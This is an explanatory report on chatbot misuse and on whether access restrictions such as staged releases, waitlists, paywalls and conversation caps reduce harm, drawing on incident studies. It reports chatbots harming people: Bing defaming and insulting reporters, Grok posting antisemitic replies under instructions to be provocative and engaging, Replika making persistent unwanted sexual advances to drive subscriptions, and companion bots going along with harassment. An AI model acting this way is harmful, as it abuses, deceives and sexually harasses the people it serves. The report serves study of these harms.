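# Chatbot Misuse for Abuse, Misinformation and Sexual Harassment, and Whether Restricting Access Works

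## What counts as chatbot misuse, and what counts as restricting access?

A chatbot is a computer program that people use by conversing with it. Early chatbots followed scripts. Those covered here, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, run on AI models that have learned from huge collections of text, and often images and sound, to produce new material on request. By early 2026, almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI systems. Some people have used chatbots to harass others, make sexual images of people without their consent, or produce false news. Some chatbots have also made unwanted sexual remarks to users or given them false information. Developers and governments have responded partly by limiting who may use the systems. They have withheld models, charged for features, barred minors, closed accounts and blocked services in whole countries.

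Whether such limits reduce harm depends on the limit and the harm. People use "misuse" to mean several different things, and a limit that works on one may do nothing about another.

### How a chatbot reaches its users

A chatbot is distinct from the model behind it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) also separates the two, treating a chatbot as a conversational interface whatever lies behind it. A developer can offer the finished product on a website or in an app. It can also rent out the model through an API, a programming interface, which lets another company build a customer-service bot while the model stays on the developer's computers. Or it can publish the model's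 weights, the numbers set during training, for anyone to download.

When people use a chatbot through a website, an app or an API, every request passes through machines controlled by the developer or a business partner, who can log the request, refuse it, or close the account that sent it. They lose that control over a model once its weights are published. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, and that users can more easily remove its safeguards and run it where nobody is monitoring them.

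### Who harms whom

Harm involving chatbots can take four forms. A user can use a chatbot to harm someone else, for instance by having it write threats to a former partner. The chatbot can harm its user, as when it makes sexual advances or encourages self-harm. It can also make false claims about the world or a named person. Finally, a user can abuse the chatbot itself by insulting it or tricking it into breaking its rules.

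Four cases show how the sorting works, and where it stops working:

- Users of Grok had it undress photographs of real women. This is harm to others. The users supplied the aim, and the women in the pictures need never have touched the system.
- In November 2024 Gemini produced a message telling a student to die, an incident that Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, use as an example. The student was the user, so this is harm to the user.
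- People have put information that a chatbot invented before courts of law. This belongs with the falsehoods, although the person who failed to check the material shares the blame.
- Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. Users tricked it into posting offensive tweets, in an incident that *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites. They abused the chatbot, and because the tweets were public they also harmed the people whom the tweets insulted. The case fits two classes.

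Researchers disagree about how to classify abuse of a chatbot that harms no one else. Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, count attacks on an AI system as misuse in their own right. Allmendinger and colleagues also have a category for such attacks, but under their rules only a living entity can be the injured party. The narrower view is more useful for judging restrictions, because tricking a chatbot matters mostly as a step towards harming someone.

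Overlap like Tay's is common enough that researchers plan for it. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) sorted the victims of 962 AI incidents into eight groups, including users, employees and prominent people, and allowed one incident to belong to several groups. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) likewise allows one incident to involve multiple harms.

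The best available counts of how often each direction occurs come from collections of news reports. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) classified 499 reported incidents by who was harmed and what went wrong. Most of the incidents harmed people who were not using the system. Malicious use figured in 198 of the 499 incidents, and hallucination, where a system presents invented claims as fact, in 56. Hallucination was prominent among systems that write text, while malicious use was the most common problem among those that make images, video or sound.

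These figures need some caution because, as Li and colleagues warn, the press may over-report sensational and familiar events such as deepfakes. Harm to users is also likely to be under-reported, because it happens in private conversations that journalists don't see.

### Misuse, malfunction and intent

Marchal and colleagues define misuse as a person or organisation deliberately using the tool in a way that may lead to harm. They exclude malfunctions, such as invented facts or biased answers, where no discernible person was behind the harm. Allmendinger and colleagues similarly decide borderline cases by asking who drove the harm. They gathered 9,001 incidents involving all kinds of AI from 2016 to September 2026, of which 43 per cent fell under the category "malicious actors and misuse".

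The same harassing message can be misuse or a malfunction, depending on whether anyone intended the harassment. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a company that tells an AI agent, a system that acts with little supervision, to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that guilt-laden follow-up messages keep customers from leaving, and it escalates until it is harassing them. This is a malfunction because nobody intended it. It would be misuse if the company had ordered the harassment.

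Companion chatbots, which developers build to act as a friend or partner over many conversations, fit this scheme less neatly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, studied conversations that users of one such chatbot, Replika, had posted online. They looked at who started each harmful exchange and how directly the chatbot took part. When Replika made sexual advances to a user who had said no, the chatbot started the harm and carried it out. When a user asked whether it was all right to hit their brother with a belt and Replika did not object, the idea came from the user. Even "malfunction" is an awkward word for the unwanted advances, because Replika sold erotic roleplay to paying adults, and some users wanted the behavior that others had refused.

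A ban on abusive users can exclude people who set out to harass, but it cannot stop a chatbot from harassing a user who has done nothing wrong. If that user is a child, an age limit might protect them by keeping them from using the chatbot.

Intent also separates misinformation from disinformation. Misinformation is any false or misleading statement, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. If a chatbot wrongly states that a local councillor has a conviction for bribery, that is misinformation, even if a reader believes it and passes it on. It becomes disinformation if a rival who knows it is false posts it before an election. Correcting the chatbot would help in both cases, but the developer would have grounds to ban a user only in the second.

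All of these are near-term harms, meaning harms that chatbots already cause or enable, as opposed to harms that people expect from more capable systems in the future. Li and colleagues distinguish "existing" risks, which have already hurt someone, from existential ones, which would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruin its prospects. Near-term harms vary in how serious they are and how long they last, and Li and colleagues argue that existing harms can build up over time into graver ones.

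### From fully closed to fully open

Access comes in degrees. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged them in six levels:

1. **Fully closed.** Nobody outside the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know that it exists.
2. **Gradual or staged.** The developer releases the system in steps and uses the time between them to study risks.
3. **Hosted.** People use the model through a website or app on the developer's servers.
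4. **Cloud-based or API.** Outside programmers can send requests to the model and sometimes adapt it, and the developer can still track what they do.
5. **Downloadable.** Anyone admitted can take the model away, though the developer holds back some parts, such as the training data.
6. **Fully open.** Everything is available to everyone, training data and code included.

Openness helps outside researchers examine a system and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, but it also makes harmful use harder to control. Between fully open and fully closed, the developer must also choose whether to open the system to the public or "gate" it by admitting only selected people.

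Most everyday restrictions are finer-grained than these levels. Solaiman lists usage limits, compulsory accounts and regional limits among the safety controls a developer can add to a release, but does not rank them. The table extends Solaiman's scheme by placing them on the gradient.

| Restriction | Where it fits on the gradient | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Waitlist | Staged release, or a gate at the hosted, API or downloadable level | The developer's choice of whom to admit, and when |
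| Usage cap | Hosted and API | A count of each user's requests |
| Paywall | Hosted and API | Payment before use |
| Age limit | Hosted, mainly | Some way to estimate or check age |
| Country block | Hosted and API | Knowledge of where a user is; a government may also order it |
| Account ban | Hosted and API | Compulsory accounts and a record of what each one did |

Nearly everything in the table falls in the middle of the gradient. A waitlist can limit who downloads a model, but not for long if one recipient shares the file. The image model Stable Diffusion began with hosted access in 2022, and its weights leaked 12 days later. Users can also get around restrictions on hosted services by sharing passwords or screens, as Solaiman notes.

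People who are allowed to use a model may still be unable to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B took at least $200,000 worth of graphics chips. That price limits access, though no developer set it as a restriction. Smaller models can run on a personal computer. An easy interface also opens a system to people with little technical skill, including those who mean harm.

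### Access restrictions and safeguards

An access restriction limits who may use a system, or how much they may use it, while a safeguard limits what the system will produce for anyone. Developers build safeguards by training the model to refuse, giving it standing instructions, or adding filters that check requests and answers. The difference shows when two people make the same request. If a subscriber gets a requested picture and a non-subscriber does not, the limit is on access, but if neither gets it, a safeguard has blocked it.

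Some measures combine access restrictions with safeguards. A service that checks ages and gives teenagers a stricter filter restricts their access to part of what it offers, and the filter is a safeguard. An account ban is a restriction, but the developer may rely on a filter's alerts to decide whom to ban.

Restrictions and safeguards fail in different ways. A restriction leaves the system just as capable for anyone who gets in, while a safeguard applies to every user but only catches what its makers thought to include. For example, the filter on Stable Diffusion mainly blocked sexual images and let violence and gore through, a choice that Solaiman describes as a normative judgement about what counts as safe.

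### Count, share and victims

Claims that a restriction "worked" may rest on the number of harmful outputs, their share of all outputs, or the number of people harmed. Zhang and colleagues give the prevalence of sexual misconduct by Replika as 16.3 per cent, but that is a share of the harmful instances they found. The same 1,678 cases make up less than 5 per cent of the 35,390 excerpts in the study. Neither figure estimates how common sexual misconduct is in Replika conversations generally, because users chose which moments to post. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 reported incidents involving children, warns that its own prevalence figures describe the collection of reports, not children's actual dealings with AI. The number of incidents can also differ from the number of people harmed. Allmendinger and colleagues, for example, count a continuing episode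 as one incident, whether it hurts one person or thousands.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a chatbot makes 1,000,000 images a day and that 20,000 of them, or 2 per cent, are sexual deepfakes, meaning sexualised images of real people made without their consent. They depict 4,000 people, each in five images made by the same user. The developer then puts the image tool behind a paywall. Nine in ten abusers leave, and so do nine in ten other users. The tool now makes 100,000 images a day, of which 2,000 are deepfakes. The number of deepfakes has fallen by 90 per cent, but their share of all images is still 2 per cent.

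If the developer instead keeps every user and adds a filter with a 90 per cent chance of stopping each deepfake, about 2,000 deepfakes still get through, this time among 982,000 images.

| | Before | Paywall | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images a day | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 982,000 |
| Sexual deepfakes | 20,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of all images | 2% | 2% | 0.2% |
| People depicted | 4,000 | 400 | about 1,640 |

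The filter looks far better than the paywall when judged by share, but far worse when judged by the number of victims. When an abuser leaves, all of that abuser's images go too, so the paywall protects nine victims in ten. The filter removes images one at a time, so the chance that at least one of a victim's five images gets past it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

The paywall's result depends on abusers leaving as readily as everyone else. If half of the abusive use remains but nine-tenths of the harmless use stops, the tool makes 108,000 images, of which 10,000 are deepfakes. That is half as many deepfakes as before, but their share of all images has risen from 2 to more than 9 per cent. Readers also can't tell from the developer's own figures, on any of the three measures, whether the abusers who left now make the same images elsewhere.

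## Why have developers held chatbots back, and were their fears borne out?

Developers began limiting access to language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. They named many of the harms people still worry about, including fake news, abusive posts, spam and bigoted answers. Some of these harms soon appeared, but they were often not the ones developers had prepared for.

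### GPT-2 and the nine-month delay

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues any text a user gives it. It was not a chatbot, though others soon built chatbots on it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four ways people might misuse it: writing misleading news, impersonating others online, mass-producing abusive or faked social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, its training data and its training code, and published only a much smaller version. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

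AI researchers normally publish their models so that others can check and build on them, and OpenAI's decision to hold back large versions of GPT-2 drew objections. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agreed that the dangers deserved debate but criticised OpenAI for hinting at them without providing evidence. Some other labs followed OpenAI's example. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* records that the makers of GROVER, a similar model, also held back their large versions.

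OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, as four versions with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. The last came out in November 2019. Between stages, OpenAI shared the larger versions with outside researchers and asked what a malicious user could do with them. A team at Cornell University had people rate how credible GPT-2's writing was. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, and the small final increase made the company more willing to release the largest version. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that many readers in the Cornell research noticed mistakes in the fake stories but explained them away because the stories seemed plausible. Another team, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies,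 trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

The model could therefore do much of what OpenAI feared. To check for such misuse, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, but no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the talk to press coverage of the launch, and it had declined by mid-May. They noted that the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and concluded that unskilled users were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought.

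This is weak evidence that the delay worked. OpenAI could watch only public forums, and it conceded that governments and sophisticated criminals would be hard to spot. Smaller versions of GPT-2 were available throughout, and by August 2019 OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. A more likely reason for the lack of visible misuse is that GPT-2 was not yet very useful to propagandists. Even on familiar topics, it produced reasonable text only about half the time, so someone had to pick out the good passages.

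Solaiman and colleagues expected this difficulty to create demand for an easy-to-use public service that could produce text in bulk. They warned that such a service could make misuse possible for people with no skills. Seven months later, OpenAI launched its own text-generation service.

### GPT-3 and the waitlist

OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. From June 2020 it offered paid access to the model through an API, at first to a limited group of approved customers. It promised to cut off anyone who used the model for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). OpenAI also gave reasons for this approach that were unrelated to abuse. The API would bring in revenue to cover the company's costs, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* reported, and models of this size were too expensive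 for most firms to run themselves.

For almost a year and a half, developers had to join a waitlist to use GPT-3. OpenAI also reviewed what they planned to build and capped how much they could use the model. It dropped the waitlist in November 2021, crediting progress with its safeguards (OpenAI, 2021). By then it offered a free content filter and could still review applications before launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 more broadly available to developers* (2021). OpenAI's rules prohibited uses involving adult topics, politics and violence.

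In March 2022 OpenAI reviewed these two years in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, one of the few accounts in which a developer compares the misuse it expected with the misuse it found. OpenAI had designed its rules and detection system mainly for risks that earlier research had led it to expect, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, a related model that writes computer code. It then caught and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including producing spam adverts for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had failed to anticipate some of these uses, and had anticipated others without expecting them to be so common.

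OpenAI limited the length of text that GPT-3 could produce because people in past influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It later ran a pilot study of longer outputs and found that the limit had little effect on violations of its policies. The company came to believe that short posts that spread misleading material or draw attention to it might be the greater danger. The limit's small effect makes sense given the abuse OpenAI was finding, because an advert for a fake cure may need only two sentences, and someone role-playing a racist fantasy can ask for it in instalments.

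The review contains several other admissions:

- OpenAI at first saw GPT-3 as an internal research project, so it removed less toxic material from the training data than it might have done.
- It was slower to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them.
- Academic safety tests often did not reflect the misuse it saw. Some left out erotic content, for example, which OpenAI had found to be correlated with misuse.

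In response, OpenAI built its own classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. It used them to detect violations and to clean the training data of later models. Some safety measures also pleased customers. Developers strongly preferred InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions and less likely to produce harmful text, and limits meant to curb spam helped them control their spending. OpenAI did not expect safety and usefulness to customers always to align. For example, fully automated copywriting may help sellers while filling the internet with poor material.

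OpenAI was reviewing itself, and it gave no exact number of abusers, no breakdown by type and no total number of users, so outsiders cannot check its conclusions. SiliconANGLE reported that tens of thousands of developers were using the service in late 2021. If every abuser was a developer, "hundreds" could mean anything from well under 1 per cent of them to several per cent, but some abusers may have been those developers' customers. The count also excludes anyone OpenAI failed to catch. The company believed that its approach had reduced harm compared with a more hands-off one, but it had not run a hands-off service to test this. Its admissions of error are more credible, because a company gains little by inventing a restriction that did not work.

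The review shows that a developer can correctly predict that people will misuse a model but prepare for the wrong people. Fears of disinformation may still have been justified, because the review could have missed skilled operators, who are the hardest to detect.

### Google's unreleased chatbots

Google had a capable chatbot nearly three years before ChatGPT. In January 2020 it described Meena, a chatbot trained on 341 gigabytes of text from public social media conversations. People judged whether each of Meena's replies made sense and was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79 per cent across the two measures, against 86 per cent for humans. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* that Google was not offering a public demonstration because of the challenges of safety and bias.

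The team behind Meena wanted at least a limited release, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, said Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's safety and fairness principles (*How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, Fox Business reprint of a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report). Microsoft's experience with Tay had also made some employees wary.

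Google developed Meena into LaMDA, a larger system, and its researchers published a technical reason for caution. *LaMDA* (2022) found that making the model bigger improved its conversation but did less for its safety or its factual grounding, meaning whether its statements rested on known sources. Google therefore also used a classifier to screen LaMDA's possible replies and let the model consult outside sources. In August 2022, it opened LaMDA to some users through an app, but only in structured scenarios.

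ChatGPT came out that November. In December Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company still had to be careful. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* reported that Dean named bias, toxicity, safety and invented answers as concerns. Less than two months later Google announced Bard, a public chatbot based partly on LaMDA's technology.

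The fear of false answers was borne out at once. Google previewed Bard and Microsoft previewed its own chatbot in February 2023, and both previews included factual errors. Meta had similar problems in 2022. Its chatbot Blenderbot made racist comments in August, and in November Meta withdrew Galactica, a tool for summarising science, after three days of criticism over inaccurate and biased output.

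Although Google kept LaMDA private, the public got access to similar chatbots from former Google employees. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who had worked on Meena and LaMDA and pressed for their release, left Google in late 2021. They founded Character Technologies, which let users create and talk to chatbots playing famous people or stock characters.

### Bing's limits on conversation length

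Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. It limited access with a waitlist, required users to sign in, and screened both requests and answers with classifiers. Within days the chatbot was insulting some of the people Microsoft had let in. Bing compared an Associated Press reporter, O'Brien, to Hitler and claimed to have evidence tying him to a 1990s murder, according to his account, *Is Bing too belligerent?* It also told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he and his spouse did not love each other, according to *Bing Unbound*.

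Microsoft blamed long conversations. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post of 15 February, it wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that the model sometimes reflected users' tone. The system's design makes this plausible. With each new message, the software also sent the model the recent conversation, Microsoft's standing instructions and some search results. Once a conversation had turned hostile, the model therefore based its next reply partly on the hostile lines.

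Two days after that post, Microsoft capped the number of turns, each consisting of one question and one reply. At the end of a session the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the old conversation from the model's input. Microsoft said that most people found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Users asked for longer chats, and the company raised the limits repeatedly:

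| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| Later in February | 6 | 60 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| By 31 March | 20 | 200 |

By the end of March, a Bing Chat conversation could again run past 15 questions, the length at which Microsoft had said problems arose. Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* reported that the company credited progress by its engineers. Microsoft later ended the waitlist too.

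It is unclear how much the caps helped. Microsoft did not publish a count of hostile replies before and after, and it was making other changes at the same time. It let users choose a more precise or more creative tone, and said it had altered behaviour that made replies seem defensive or adversarial. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reported that Bing would also no longer discuss itself, and argued that short sessions would make it harder for users to gradually talk the chatbot past its safeguards. Contrary to the company's explanation, O'Brien found Bing defensive after only a handful of questions, so a five-turn limit might have shortened that quarrel without preventing it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, told O'Brien that the problem went beyond tone, because the chatbot sometimes defamed people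 and could suggest that users harm others.

Even so, Microsoft had a better reason for this cap than OpenAI had for limiting the length of GPT-3's output. Microsoft had seen the chatbot misbehave and identified a likely cause, whereas OpenAI had guessed what abusers would want to write.

### Safety, reputation or money?

Some critics have suspected that developers talk about safety to hide other motives. Early critics accused OpenAI of withholding GPT-2 to create hype. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), by a former OpenAI intern, discussed this accusation within weeks of the announcement. The decision did bring publicity, but OpenAI released the full model for free nine months later, which would be odd if it had withheld the model for profit.

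OpenAI's motives for restricting GPT-3 are harder to judge. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that the company had gone from withholding its text generator for fear of misuse to selling one. Microsoft soon obtained an exclusive licence to the model, according to *OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist* (2021). Keeping the weights private let OpenAI both charge customers and ban abusers, and it gave both reasons. Either motive would have led to the same API, so that choice cannot show which mattered more.

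Google executives themselves cited the risk to the company's reputation. Dean told staff that Google had more "reputational risk" than a small start-up if it gave people wrong information, CNBC reported. Current and former employees told the Wall Street Journal that leaders also worried about search advertising, which brought in most of the parent company's revenue. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, a reprint of a Washington Post report from January 2023, explains that a chatbot that gives one direct answer leaves less room for adverts than a page of links and could make Google more liable if the answer is harmful. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's Ethical AI team, told the Post that Google had been slow because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. Gebru had left in a bitter dispute; she says Google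 fired her, which Google denies. She is therefore not a neutral witness, but the executives' own words support part of her account.

A Google spokesman gave a different explanation, that a research prototype is a long way from a product that people can safely use every day. This is compatible with a fear for the company's reputation, because a chatbot that insults users or invents facts harms people, and that harm damages its maker's name. The timing of Google's later decision to give Bard to testers is stronger evidence against its explanation, because the competition had changed much more in those two months than the technology had. The company said that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products, and that with so much excitement about chatbots, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

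For *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane, a legal scholar at Oxford, studied the GPT-2 and GPT-3 releases through 42 interviews with 37 people in and around AI research between 2019 and 2021. Shevlane looks for explanations beyond the obvious one, that labs were responding appropriately to real risks. One is that the field's existing institutions, such as its custom of publishing code openly, limited what developers could try. Shevlane has no strong answer as to why large technology companies fund research labs, but lists prestige, marketing, later profit and a genuine interest in advancing AI as possible reasons. Most researchers Shevlane emailed did not reply, those who did were probably unusually interested in risk or publishing, and several seemed defensive. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how researchers argued about openness than of why a particular company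 acted.

The developers' safety concerns seem to have been real but not their only reasons. Their motives do not determine whether a restriction works, though they may affect how long it lasts. Google stayed cautious through three years of requests from its own engineers, then relented within months of a rival's success.

### What developers hold back in 2026

By 2026, developers were holding back their strongest models mainly because those models were so good at hacking into computer systems. They seldom delay a whole model over abuse or sexual content. Instead they restrict particular features by age or payment, as when xAI put Grok's image tool behind a paywall. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, written for companies that build on its models, makes the same division. It refers them to cybersecurity checks that OpenAI runs itself, and to separate guidance for applications that serve minors.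 For other unsafe content, it offers them a free moderation tool and the option of building their own filter.

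## When does a chatbot abuse or sexually harass its own user?

Microsoft blamed Bing's insults on long conversations. Other chatbots have abused their users for different reasons. Some repeated what hostile users had taught them or what they had learned from private conversations. Others followed instructions to be provocative, or belonged to companies that made money from sexual content. The cause largely determines which remedy can work.

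### Hostile users, private chats and loose instructions

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay picked up language from the people who talked to it, and a hostile minority soon had it posting racist remarks, changing what it might say to everyone else. Microsoft quickly shut it down. Two days after the launch, the company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised for Tay's "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Banning the hostile users or checking what Tay learned before it could repeat it might have helped.

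Lee Luda, a chatbot from the Seoul start-up Scatter Lab, had learned from people before its release. It had the persona of a 20-year-old student and attracted more than 750,000 people on Facebook Messenger in less than a month. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* reports that in January 2021 users complained that the chatbot used vulgar, racist and homophobic language with them and demeaned disabled people.

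Scatter Lab had developed Lee Luda with about 9.4 billion sentences that roughly 600,000 people had written on KakaoTalk, a messaging service. The company took them from two of its other apps, one of which gave dating advice to people who submitted their chats. It did not delete or encrypt the personal details in the chats, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. Kim (2021) reported in the Korea Times that Lee Luda later gave out app users' names, addresses and bank account numbers. It was evidently reproducing parts of those private chats, so they are a likely source of the insults too.

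Banning hostile users would not have removed that material. The law was also easier to apply to the data than to the abuse. In April 2021 South Korea's privacy regulator ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, about $92,900, for eight breaches of personal information law. Users also brought a class action over the use of their messages. A Seoul court ruled in June 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the case as under appeal.

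Grok's outburst in July 2025 came at least partly from its standing instructions. Grok answers people publicly on X, as Twitter is now called. On 8 July it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", until xAI paused it that evening. The company said that an update had brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Its staff then ran experiments to find out which lines were responsible, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). They blamed three:

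- One told Grok to speak bluntly and not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct".
- One told it to understand the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reflect them.
- One told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other rules and to reinforce any hate speech already in a thread. Bing had sometimes copied its users' tone by accident, whereas Grok had instructions to do so.

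This explanation is incomplete, because some of the antisemitic replies came without any prompting from users. Over the previous weekend, xAI had also told Grok in its public instructions not to shy away from politically incorrect claims (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025). xAI and its owner, Elon Musk, also disagreed about whether the model was at fault. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model (iHeart, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025). Musk then wrote that several hours of work on the instructions had not solved the problem, because there was "too much garbage" in the model itself (Maginative, *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*, 2025).

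Both could be right, since an instruction can bring out hateful text only if the model has learned to write it. xAI could remove the instructions within a day, but Musk expected a more thorough fix to come from a new model.

### Sexual advances that sold subscriptions

Luka, the company behind Replika, had a financial reason to let its chatbot flirt, because it sold erotic features to subscribers and a sexual advance could advertise them. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) studied complaints about Replika in Google's app store, in which users repeatedly described the same sales method. The chatbot would start a romantic or sexual exchange, or send a blurred picture of itself in underwear, and the app would then ask for money to continue. One reviewer received such an offer at the seventh message of a first conversation.

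This paywall kept erotic content from people who had not paid, but it also helped to cause harm by giving the company a reason to tempt them with that content. Paying did not reliably end the advances. Some subscribers reported that Replika flirted with them even when they had set it to act as a sibling or mentor.

Training may also have played a part. Luka's chief executive said in 2021 that Replika ran on the company's own version of GPT-2, adjusted using feedback from users. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research that most of Replika's users are young men, who are more inclined than others to start offensive conversations with chatbots. If those users rewarded explicit replies, the chatbot would have learned to send them to everyone. In Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, Razi argues that the harassment probably came from training on users' conversations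 without screening out the harmful ones, and that it was not a malfunction. Razi inferred this from how the chatbot behaved, not from Luka's training records.

The dates fit the commercial explanation more closely. Complaints of harassment surged around September 2022, when Replika's characters began sending selfies, including erotic ones from female characters. They peaked at 2.97 per cent of the month's reviews that December, when male characters gained the same feature. The peak came just before the press began covering the story, so the coverage cannot have caused it. Complaints fell after Luka restricted erotic features in early 2023.

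### What 800 complaints can show

The Drexel team started with 154,315 English-language reviews posted between September 2017 and October 2023. It dropped the shortest and the longest, then used software to pick out the negative ones, which left 35,105. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, searched these for complaints of unwanted sexual behaviour and flagged 1,040. The researchers read them all and rejected 240 as false alarms, leaving 800.

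Those 800 make up 2.3 per cent of the negative reviews (800 ÷ 35,105) and 0.5 per cent of all the reviews collected (800 ÷ 154,315). The figure is probably too low even as a count of complaints, because the team had dropped 51,730 reviews for their length, including the longest ones, where reviewers had the most room to describe an incident. Human checkers also read only the reviews that GPT-3.5 had flagged, apart from a test sample of 500.

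Of the 800 reviews, 177 described a chatbot that persisted after the user had objected. Another 106 mentioned unwanted sexual photos or requests for photos, and 93 described sexual content used to sell upgrades. In 85, users had tried and failed to stop the behaviour with downvotes, commands or relationship settings. A review could fall into several of these groups, and 317 gave too little detail to classify. The 177 are 22 per cent of the 800 complaints and about 0.1 per cent of the reviews collected, not "22% of users", as Drexel's press summary describes them.

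These percentages are not estimates of how many users Replika harassed. Replika had more than 10 million registered users by October 2024, few of them can have written one of these reviews, and nobody knows how often harassed users complain. If one in 20 did, 800 complaints would represent 16,000 people, and if one in 500 did, they would represent 400,000. Reviewers may also differ from other users, because anger prompts people to write and those who enjoyed the erotic messages had nothing to report. The reviews do establish that the problem recurred over six years and that the chatbot often continued after users said no.

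### Counting abuse in conversations

Researchers have also looked for abuse in the conversations themselves, though mostly in ones that users had chosen to post on Reddit, a discussion site. Zhang and colleagues found verbal abuse by Replika, such as telling a user "You're worthless", in 658 of their 35,390 excerpts, which is 1.9 per cent of the excerpts and 6.4 per cent of the harmful instances. They used GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, for most of the sorting, and it may have labelled excerpts as harmful more readily than people did. Overall, 29.3 per cent of the excerpts were classed as harmful, compared with 22.7 per cent of the 2,000 that the researchers read themselves.

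*Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 30,000 posted dialogues with Replika, Character.AI and other companion chatbots. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 26.78 per cent of them for extreme harassment, violence, sexual content or self-harm. This figure covers messages from both users and chatbots, and such a filter cannot distinguish welcome sexual messages from unwelcome ones.

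Chu and colleagues conclude that users overwhelmingly start the harmful exchanges, but their counts are more mixed. In the opening turn, harassment first appeared in users' messages 827 times and in chatbots' messages 679 times. In the second turn, it first appeared more often in chatbots' messages, by 780 to 529, and the same was true in later turns. The chatbots played along with about 45 per cent of users' harassing messages and 60 to 70 per cent of their sexual or violent ones, and seldom refused. These shares are rough, because the model that classified the replies matched human judges only 61 per cent of the time.

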